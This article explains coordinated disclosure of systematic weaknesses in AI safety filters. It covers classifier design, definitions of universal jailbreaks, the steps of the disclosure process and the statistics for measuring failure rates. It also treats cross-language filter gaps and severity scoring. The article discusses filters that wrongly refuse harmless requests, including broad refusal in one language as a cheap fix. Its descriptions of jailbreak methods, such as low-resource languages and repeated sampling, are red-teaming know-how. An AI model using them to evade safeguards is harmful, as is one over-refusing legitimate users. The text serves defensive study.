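# Responsible disclosure of systematic weaknesses in AI safety filters

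## Safety filters, systematic weaknesses and coordinated disclosure

A safety filter is any part of an AI system meant to stop harmful requests or harmful outputs. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use filters to keep the models from helping with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Every filter makes mistakes, and some recur across a whole class of requests. These systematic weaknesses affect everyone who uses the model. Responsible disclosure, which many practitioners now call coordinated disclosure, means telling the maker about such a weakness privately and publishing it later, after a repair or on an agreed date. The practice comes from software security, where it is about thirty years old, and researchers disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

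### One request through a filter

In June 2026, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5. The next day, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and its safety filter intervened, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes most of the safeguards involved.

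Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It planned a similar programme for selected biology researchers. The journalist had Fable 5, the public version, so the full set of classifiers applied to the question.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (querying a model on a large scale to train a competing one). When one flags a request or output, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice, as happened with the protein question.

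*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, built by Anthropic's researchers, which screens traffic in two stages. The first is a probe, a test that takes very little extra compute because it uses numbers the model already computes while processing a text. Exchanges that score high on the probe go to a second stage, which uses more compute and combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. The previous generation used one classifier for the input and another for the output, each working alone. Because a flag at the first stage leads only to further screening and doesn't affect the user, the engineers can set a low threshold for flagging.

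Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but on its own this layer is weak against a determined person. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safety filter, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with no classifiers around it. The first generation of classifiers cut that to 4.4%. The last part of the filter works after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests, which a check on any single exchange could miss.

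A filter can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, which is called a false positive. A stricter threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, such as students. Better design can reduce both kinds of error at once. Anthropic reports that the first-generation classifiers added refusals on 0.38% of harmless queries, while their successor refused 0.05% during a month of traffic on one model.

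With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives and chose to send most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. The safeguards triggered in somewhat under 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because it counts sessions and includes correct blocks, but it reflects much broader filtering. The protein question was clearly harmless, but it may have been the kind of request the engineers meant the classifier to catch, so whether it was a false positive depends on the definition. When Anthropic described the successor model, Fable 5.1, in September 2026, it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". By that measure, Fable 5.1 produced fewer than Fable 5 had at launch. The protein question got a normal answer soon after the journalist first asked it.

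The journalist could at least see the block. Anthropic originally planned to degrade Fable 5's answers silently when a request seemed aimed at building rival frontier models, but switched to a visible fallback after about a day of protest. The change matters for disclosure because users who get a silently degraded answer can't tell that a filter caused it, so they have nothing to report.

Errors in the other direction are harder to count, since the people who find them often have reason to keep quiet. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic thinks that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, and that the realistic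 aim is to make them slow and costly enough that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale. If so, some weaknesses will be found only after release, some of them by outsiders.

### When a failure is systematic

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter to explain why one prompt that gets past a safety filter proves little. Users expect a spam filter to miss a message now and then, and a report of one missed message gives the vendor at most another training example. Even thousands of missed messages may not change how the filter works. A report of an easy procedure for getting past the filter is far more valuable, because the vendor may have to do more than update a dataset and wait for the next scheduled retraining.

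A systematic weakness is a failure that recurs across a whole class of requests, models or users. An error that occurs only once can also be worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues write that some outputs may be unacceptable to a developer even once, while others may become an issue only over billions of data points, and that where a given error falls in that range can only be judged case by case.

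Anthropic's researchers have made the idea measurable for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a single method that would get the model to answer them. They called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high for detail as the answer of a model without safeguards. Under the definition they adopt, a universal jailbreak consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain. The Fable 5 announcement sets a higher bar, requiring that the user be able to deal with the model as if its safeguards were absent. A minor jailbreak, by contrast, works only in narrow contexts or needs fresh effort for each new situation. A method could easily meet the first definition of universal but not the second, so anyone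 reporting a universal jailbreak needs to specify the range of questions or uses it covers.

A weakness in a safety filter can affect everyone who shares that filter, starting with the users of a single model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, note that people use Anthropic's Claude through its website, through a programming interface, and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Customers of those products are a second group, and some of them may not know which model they are using.

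Another group holds copies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2025) cites the Llama family of language models, which other developers have adapted for medical use. A defect can carry over to a copy used in a setting where it matters much more, or much less. The paper gives the example of a vision system that confuses red with green, which is a nuisance at a supermarket checkout but a danger in a self-driving car.

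A weakness can also affect everyone who writes in a particular language, whichever product they use. If a developer trained and tested a filter mostly in English, the filter may miss harmful requests in another language or block harmless ones. Some weaknesses affect more than one company, since the same technique can work on many vendors' models. Others may affect only one user. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in an early report on the subject that when a system adapts to each user, one user's version can have a weakness that the others lack.

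### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

People from different professions use different words when they report these failures. Longpre and colleagues, who surveyed twelve reporting systems to build a common one, settled on four terms. A flaw, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard, the term safety engineers use, and vulnerability, the term security professionals use, have the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

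Suppose a filter reliably misses requests for malicious software in one language. The flaw exists from the day the filter goes live, even if nobody has noticed it. A safety engineer would call it a hazard, and a security tester would call it a vulnerability. If somebody uses the gap and a company loses its files, that event is an incident. The cybersecurity definition that Bieringer and colleagues adopt is broader and also counts events that only potentially jeopardize a system. An organisation that accepts only reports of incidents in the stricter sense, which requires actual harm, will turn away a researcher who found the gap before anyone exploited it.

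### The coordinated sequence

Someone who has found a weakness can keep it secret (non-disclosure), publish every detail without waiting for a repair (full disclosure), or tell the vendor first and publish after a repair or an agreed date (coordinated disclosure). Software researchers argued over full disclosure for years before most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded before coordinated disclosure became accepted practice. It dates from 1988, the year the Morris worm disabled a good part of the early internet. It acts as a coordinator, a third party that passes a report to all affected vendors and manages the timing of disclosure. Two international standards cover the vendor's side of the work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers external communication, from receiving reports to publishing information about the remedy,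 and ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal investigation and repair.

The older name, "responsible disclosure", is still common in AI papers. Many practitioners have dropped it because it implies that a researcher who publishes early is irresponsible, even if the vendor has ignored the report for a year, and it implies no matching duty for the vendor. "Coordinated disclosure" describes what the parties do without judging their conduct.

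The sequence begins with a private report. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a secure web form that allows the finder to stay anonymous. It makes three items compulsory: the affected product, a description of the problem, and the steps to reproduce it. The demonstration should be harmless. (For a web page that is usually easy. For a safety filter it is awkward, since the obvious proof that a filter has failed is a harmful answer.)

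Next the vendor acknowledges the report, within five working days under the sample policy in the toolkit. The guide advises against pressing the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Triage comes next, and the sample policy allows ten working days for it. Staff try to reproduce the problem, rate its severity on a consistent scale, and either assign it for repair or close it, for example because it has already been reported or is outside the vendor's scope. The vendor sends the finder periodic updates during the repair and may invite the finder to test the fix afterwards.

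The finder agrees to keep quiet during this process, a period called the embargo. Practice varies over what ends it. Under the NCSC's sample policy, the vendor welcomes requests to publish once it has resolved the problem, and under the toolkit, vendors need not commit to timescales. Other researchers work to a fixed date. Cattell and colleagues describe a team that found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data, reported it privately to OpenAI, and published after 90 days. A fixed date prevents a slow vendor from delaying publication indefinitely, but the finder may then publish a weakness that still works.

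The public advisory describes what the weakness affects and what users should do about it. In software, it normally carries an identifier from the CVE catalogue, a public register of known vulnerabilities that the MITRE Corporation manages. The last step is to credit whoever reported the weakness, with a thank-you page, a letter of appreciation or possibly some merchandise. The NCSC advises vendors to ask before naming anyone.

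### Why filter failures fit the CVE catalogue badly

The catalogue defines a vulnerability as a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from an exploitable weakness and, when exploited, damages the component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone could then read or alter what they should not, or make the service unavailable.

A jailbroken chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without leaking private data or interrupting the service. Whether its integrity has been harmed is debatable. Bieringer and colleagues class attacks that change a model's output by tampering with its input as attacks on integrity, but the chatbot's answer is fluent and perhaps accurate, and it will go on serving other users normally. The definition counts damage to the component, while the people at risk are outside the system. The definition fits no better when a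 filter wrongly blocks harmless questions from one group of users.

Cattell and colleagues describe further difficulties that would remain even under a more generous reading. Ordinary software is either exploitable or not, but a model's answers vary between tries, so a claim about it has to meet a statistical standard. Most commercial models run on the vendor's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using, and outsiders cannot reproduce a report once the vendor changes something. Fixing a flaw may require retraining the model or redefining its purpose.

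The record up to 2024 supports their view. They counted two entries in the catalogue for machine-learning problems. In 2019 the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector, a machine-learned filter for files. CERT/CC issued a public note about it, but the weakness never received a catalogue number.

Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, replaces the universal definition with one relative to each product. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer has defined for the model. The developer must therefore record both in an extended version of the model card, the document that accompanies many models. Intent is what the system is for, with numbers where possible, such as a maximum rate of false positives. Scope lists the known problems that the developer does not expect to fix in the next year. Suppose a language model's card lists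 hate speech as a possible output, but the card for the whole system lists a filter that blocks it. Hate speech that gets past the filter is then a flaw, and anyone can report it. A rate of wrongful blocking above the stated maximum is also a flaw, although the CVE definition would not cover it.

A report consists of sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that they violate the card. The vendor first checks whether the samples show what the reporter claims, and then whether the behaviour falls outside intent and scope. It may also object that the samples are biased, or ask for more. If the submission fails, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine data too sensitive for the reporter to see. In ordinary software disclosure, a reporter's only recourse after a rejection is to go public. Accepted samples stay on file for periodic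 retesting, since a problem fixed in one version can return in the next.

Because the developer writes the card, it could shrink its obligations by promising little. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for one Mistral model as too sparse for the process to work. They offer a partial remedy, a clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the developer never planned for them. The definition in FLARE-AI goes further by counting violations of an implicit policy as well as an explicit one. This closes the loophole but leads to more argument over what the implicit policy was.

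### The case against adapting security practice

Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing methods from cybersecurity or general AI incident reporting to AI security is "doomed to fail". They list seven ways AI differs from ordinary software.

Three of the problems concern the weaknesses themselves. Most AI weaknesses are already known in general form and apply to nearly every model, so a catalogue of them is of little use to defenders. Attacks can occur with each query, which could overwhelm a process in which engineers, lawyers and press officers confer over each case. Reliable defences for large models mostly do not exist. Two more problems concern evidence. The model and its data are often trade secrets, which makes a report hard to verify, and it may be impossible to prove whether bad data, reused parameters or faulty code caused the behaviour. The last two are that the same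 model serves very different applications, and that practitioners often fail to distinguish an attack on the AI from an ordinary break-in with the same result.

The lack of reliable defences is the biggest problem for coordinated disclosure. An embargo is meant to give the vendor time to fix a weakness, but if no fix is coming, the delay protects users only until someone else finds it. Bieringer and colleagues consider how to disclose responsibly under these conditions an open question. They suggest disclosure datasets, in which organisations pool harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that everyone can use them in the next round of hardening and vendors have time to adjust access and other protections. They also want an independent body to receive reports and vouch for them.

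These remedies are less radical than the slogan. A trusted third party, a delay before publication and better model cards all have counterparts in the process that Cattell and colleagues adapted from software, and they had already said that existing processes were insufficient without substantial changes. The objection does establish that "repair" cannot be assumed. CSET had reached a milder version of this conclusion, advising the field to expect slow and partial fixes and to address warnings to users as well as vendors, because users would have to do more of the work of protection.

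Anthropic's classifiers offer some evidence that a developer can partly fix a systematic weakness once it is known. After Anthropic's researchers found two classes of attack that got past the first generation, they redesigned the system. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design. They found 2 in 226,000 against the first version of the new one, and 1 in 198,000 against the finished system. Anthropic was testing its own product, and with counts this small, chance could account for much of the difference. The results are still encouraging, but the improvement required a new architecture rather than a patch, and it was possible only because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but the copies that people have already downloaded will remain vulnerable.

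## Showing that a weakness is systematic and whom it affects

A single harmful answer from a model shows that its filter can fail. To show that the failure is systematic, a tester has to estimate how often it happens across a class of requests, and then find out which models, products and languages share it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing that produces an example from testing that produces a rate. They criticize the rates, many of which cannot support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

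### The test

The tester first defines the class of requests, such as requests for malicious software, and fixes a set of them before trying any. If the tester adds requests during testing, the ones that get past the filter tend to stay in the set, which inflates the success rate. The tester also removes near-duplicates, since five wordings of one request are closer to one observation than to five, and excludes any requests used to develop the jailbreak, since it may work only on those.

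A full answer to each request should also break the vendor's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A model that answers a harmless question is working properly, so a report based on such prompts may describe a weakness that does not exist.

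The tester then runs each request several times, because a model's answers vary between tries. The tester also adds harmless controls, which are requests on the same topic and in the same language that the model should answer. Without them, a model that refuses everything or cannot produce a coherent sentence would look perfectly safe. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) includes such controls in its dataset, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, so that the context stays the same and only the intent changes.

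If the weakness is a jailbreak, it should also be applied to the harmless control requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on the same 264 prompts, first without and then with known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. Those systems may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Applying the same jailbreaks to harmless requests would help to test that.

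Next, the tester keeps the requests fixed and varies the model, its version, the access route and the language one at a time. If a failure appears in several versions, the vendor's updates haven't fixed it. If it appears only in one company's product, it may come from that company's settings, and the model's developer then can't fix it alone. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, version, access route and location to repair a flaw effectively (location matters because of local laws), but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The tester should record these details and the date for every run, since a vendor can change a hosted model from one day to the next.

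### Twelve requests out of forty

Suppose 12 of 40 requests get through. The observed rate is 30%, but another forty requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the rate for the whole class, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For small tests with yes-or-no results, the Wilson interval works well. If p is the observed share, n the number of requests and z = 1.96, its limits are:

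(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the filter fails on 12 of 40 tests, the interval for its failure rate is 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%. The tester can claim that the filter fails on a substantial part of the class, but not that the failure rate is a third rather than a fifth.

The more familiar textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width when every result is the same, which suggests certainty even after a handful of questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a similar weakness in bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data. With 30 yes-or-no results, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true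 value about 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

Suppose none of the 40 gets through. If the filter fails on a share r of the class, the chance that it blocks all forty randomly chosen requests is (1 − r)⁴⁰. That chance is still 5% at r = 7.2%, so a true failure rate of up to about 7% can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of about 9%. The same arithmetic applies when a vendor retests after a repair. To lower the 7% bound to 1%, the vendor would need to test about 300 requests without a failure.

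Repeating the same requests gives a better estimate for each request, but only more requests give a better estimate for the class, so the request is the unit to count. Ten runs of each of the forty requests, with 120 successes in 400 runs, would give a Wilson interval of 26% to 35%. That interval is too narrow, because the tester still knows about only forty requests, and runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) shows the same problem in tests of how language models play games. Intervals that kept related trials together were a median of 4.1 times as wide as intervals that treated every trial as independent.

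The tester also has to decide in advance when a request counts as having got through. If one success in K independent tries is enough, and each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that the request gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that succeeds on 1% of tries. Such a request has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the filter is no weaker. The paper also reports an experiment with Llama 2, a model from 2023. None of 50 plainly worded harmful requests worked in the baseline test, but half of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers asked each one 100 times.

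Both rates are correct, but the rate for a single try is closer to what a casual user would encounter, while the rate for a hundred tries is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. A report that gives a rate without the number of tries is hard to use, and a vendor that retests with a different number may wrongly conclude that it has fixed the weakness.

### What counts as getting through

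The choice of judge can matter even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested three older open-weight models on harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 96.0% of cases succeeded. When another AI model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing, the figure fell to 2.7%, or 4 cases in 150. The researchers then read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

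A judge with a known error rate distorts the result in a predictable way. If r is the true failure rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real failures the judge catches) × r + (share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − r).

A judge that wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers will report about 4 failures in 40 answers for a filter that never fails. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge's overall accuracy does not protect against misleading results. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

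The tester should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, separately for each model and language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes did this. The AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, which the judge often marked as acceptable.

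### Comparison with weaker models and ordinary search

A filter may fail on 30% of a class and still release very little information. In the jailbreak tests described above, Anthropic's researchers compared each answer with that of a model without safeguards. This comparison shows how much of the model's knowledge a jailbreak released, but not whether people could already find the same information elsewhere.

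To find out whether the filter was blocking anything attackers can't easily get elsewhere, the tester gives the same requests to a weaker model that anyone can use, and to a person with a search engine and a fixed amount of time. Graders then score all the answers on one scale without knowing where each came from. If the weaker model also gives good answers to 11 of the 12 requests that got through, the filter was withholding at most one answer that is hard to get elsewhere. If the weaker model and the searcher manage only 3 of the 12, the filter was blocking something that attackers can't easily get, and the report is more urgent. The difference between what attackers get by bypassing the filter and what they could get without doing so is called capability gain, and it is one of the scales on which people rate a weakness.

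Comparing the model's answers with search results or a weaker model's answers can mislead. Someone searching may find every fact in an answer and still not know how to put them together, which the model may do well. Graders need enough expertise to notice when a confident answer is wrong. If the weakness concerns one language, testers also need to ask the weaker model in English, because an attacker could do that and translate the answer.

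An easier comparison, which people often forget, is to repeat the plain question. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary more, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, most of the jailbreaks had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges and many of the prompts were not really harmful, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, a finder who reports an elaborate jailbreak should check that it works better than repeating the plain question.

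None of this applies to false positives, where the person who loses out is the one the filter has blocked.

### Languages with weaker filters

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that harmful requests in low-resource languages could get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Researchers have since examined how large the gap between languages is and whether it consists of harmful help or something else.

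Vij and colleagues report on the broadest official test, in which institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and native speakers checked the translations. Human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other.

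Results in languages other than English were usually slightly worse, within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese lagged, as did Kiswahili, so the gap isn't confined to languages with little training text. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 percentage points below the best other language. The institutes did a single run per language on models released in 2024, and they present the results as indicative.

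Canadian annotators who reviewed the Cantonese answers found that some of the translated "harmful" requests were lawful in Canada. The copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for example, expired there in 2016. A tester who translates a fixed set of requests therefore has to recheck whether each one is harmful for the community in question.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) follows most of the procedure described above on a scale that one person can manage. Dahir, an independent researcher and native speaker of Somali, put 100 harmful requests in English and Somali to four small open-weight models from 2024. Each model answered each request once. An AI judge sorted the answers, and Dahir checked a sample and labelled the 34 answers that the judge declined to classify.

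| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Because the requests come in pairs, Dahir could use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the two languages gave different results. Gemma had 40 such pairs, and in all 40 it refused the request in English but not in Somali. If language made no difference, the refusal in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be in either language, and the chance of a split as one-sided as 40 to 0 would be 2 × (½)⁴⁰, about two in a trillion.

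The gap in refusals is real, but most of the answers behind it were useless because they were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Dahir counted 30 answers out of 400 in Somali that complied with a harmful request, and only nine of those were coherent Somali. All nine came from Gemma, the model with the smallest gap. Gemma also gave helpful answers to 32% of 50 harmless requests in Somali, while three other models did so for 2% or fewer, which helps to explain the difference. A filter gap is likely to become more dangerous as a model gets better at the language, unless the filter improves too.

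*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately and reports that models often answer both kinds in lower-resource languages. It also reports that harmful requests in these languages can still be told apart from harmless ones, though less clearly, using the numbers a model computes while reading them, but that the models often don't refuse the harmful ones. This is fairly encouraging for vendors, since they may not have to teach a model from scratch what is harmful in each language.

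The most recent evidence comes from an October 2026 study by Azime and colleagues, which covered ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. They had an AI model, Grok 3, generate scenarios and prompts for particular countries instead of translating a general benchmark. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the prompts, and the test set had about 1,000 prompts per language. The researchers measured how well classifiers told safe prompts from unsafe ones using F1, a score that combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers scored 53.1% or less, which is close to what guessing would achieve, since roughly half the prompts were safe. The commercial models generally did much better.

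The researchers also had several models answer the prompts, and an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each answer handled the risk. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, scored 68.5 and 87.5, and a smaller Gemma 4 model scored 46.3 and 82.2. Luna, the top scorer, belongs to the same OpenAI series as the judge, and AI judges sometimes give higher scores to related models, so its lead may be somewhat inflated. Such bias would less easily explain the gap between English and African languages within the Gemma models. On this evidence, the language gap has become small in at least one leading commercial model but remains large in the open-weight models that developers can run cheaply themselves.

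Azime and colleagues found many cases of what they call "incidental non-assistance", in which a model gave no harmful help because its answer was too poor to be useful. These cases need their own category, because a tester who counts them as refusals will overestimate the filter's effectiveness, and one who counts them as harmful answers will underestimate it.

### Harmless speech that a filter blocks

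Filters can also fail a community by blocking its ordinary speech. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from the people who labelled the training data. A filter like this can look accurate on average because its errors fall mainly on one group of speakers.

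Recent language models differ widely in how often they refuse questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports how often models explicitly declined a question without giving any useful information. GPT-4o, from 2024, declined 1.50% of the questions in Swahili and 2.00% in Zulu, against 0.44% overall. With 400 questions per language, those two languages account for 14 of its 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of all questions and Gemini-3-Flash none. The counts are small, and the problem has almost disappeared in the newer models, at least for medical questions.

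Smaller models refuse harmless requests much more often. In Dahir's test, Aya-23-8B refused 34% of those in Somali. Azime and colleagues found that, among specialised classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts in African languages, while the others tended to flag safe ones. A developer who swaps one of these classifiers for another could therefore miss fewer harmful prompts but block more users with safe ones, with little change in the overall score. A report should give the two error rates separately.

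### What a language gap changes about disclosure

For many weaknesses, the finder can tell the public who is at risk without revealing the method. This is difficult when a filter fails in a particular language, because anyone with a translation tool can try the method once an advisory names the language. But if the advisory omits the language, its speakers cannot tell that the warning applies to them, and neither can a company about to offer a chatbot in that language.

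One way around this is to name the affected language but not the model. Vij and colleagues published results for each language but called the two models A and B. Dahir named the models and the language but kept the answers private. Either choice is easier to defend for open-weight models, because no central fix is coming and developers need to know what they are deploying. For a hosted model that the vendor can fix, there is a stronger case for telling the vendor the language privately and naming it publicly after the fix.

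A vendor's quickest fix may be to make the filter refuse nearly everything in the language. A retest using only harmful requests would then show complete success, even though speakers of the language had lost the use of the product. The report should therefore include the harmless controls and their results, and the finder should ask the vendor to include those controls in the retest. Vendors have better options than broad refusal. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with only 270 million parameters on their data, and it performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size.

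The people who could spot such a repair are often absent from the discussion. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing their reporting system, and acknowledge that most were from North American and European organisations. An English-speaking researcher who finds a gap through machine translation may not be able to tell a harmful answer from nonsense, or a fair refusal from a rude one. Vij and colleagues note that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejection because they consider it impolite, so a polite deflection may be a refusal. The finder should have a fluent speaker check the results before reporting them, and the vendor should do the same before closing the case.

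### Evidence that nobody should collect

A vendor normally wants to see the output that proves a filter has failed, but for some failures the finder must not produce or keep that output. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, whether real or generated by AI. Longpre and colleagues treat it as subject to strict liability, meaning that a person can commit the offence without bad intent. Possessing the evidence may be illegal, and so may submitting it to the vendor. Good intentions, or a vendor's permission to test, may not provide a defence.

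Few reporting systems prepare people for cases that involve illegal material. Of the twelve that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material in its form, although Google's programme directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. The first stage of Longpre and colleagues' own form includes a question about whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the ordinary submission stops and the form refers the person to the appropriate authorities.

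The safe course is not to test for this failure at all. Someone who comes across it by accident should make no further attempts and should contact the authority or hotline that handles such material in their country, which can also advise on anything already on the device. If they then tell the vendor, they should describe the failure in words only, without any image, screenshot or prompt that would reproduce the content. They can give the model, the version, the access route, the time of the exchange and the kind of content that appeared. Where the vendor keeps records of traffic, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, its staff can use the time and the account to find the exchange.

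## Rating how serious a weakness is

Once a tester has shown that a weakness is systematic, the vendor has to decide how urgently to repair it. A vendor with thirty open reports can't fix them all at once, but it can use severity ratings to decide which to fix first. The vendor and the tester also need to agree roughly on how dangerous the weakness is before they can set the length of an embargo.

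Governments also need a severity rating to decide when to step in. Anthropic complains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they have no agreed standard for this, and that developers have none for which findings to handle first. The company had just withdrawn the model for nearly three weeks under US export controls, over a jailbreak it considered minor. CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government match its response to the jailbreak's severity. The responses would range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

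The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) already rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends heavily on damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, so, like the CVE definition, it is a poor fit for a chatbot's harmful answer. Even for software, it is a poor guide to what to fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the practitioner newsletter Resilient Cyber, points out that the score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced its CVSS-driven repair mandates with a decision method that considers more of the context.

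### The four axes of the CJS scale

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

To score capability gain, the grader compares one successful use of the jailbreak with what attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker still needs the expertise that the jailbreak was meant to replace. For example, if the model lists twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs that expertise to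 pick out the real ones.

Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because many attacks take several steps, and a jailbreak that helps with only one leaves the attacker to manage the rest.

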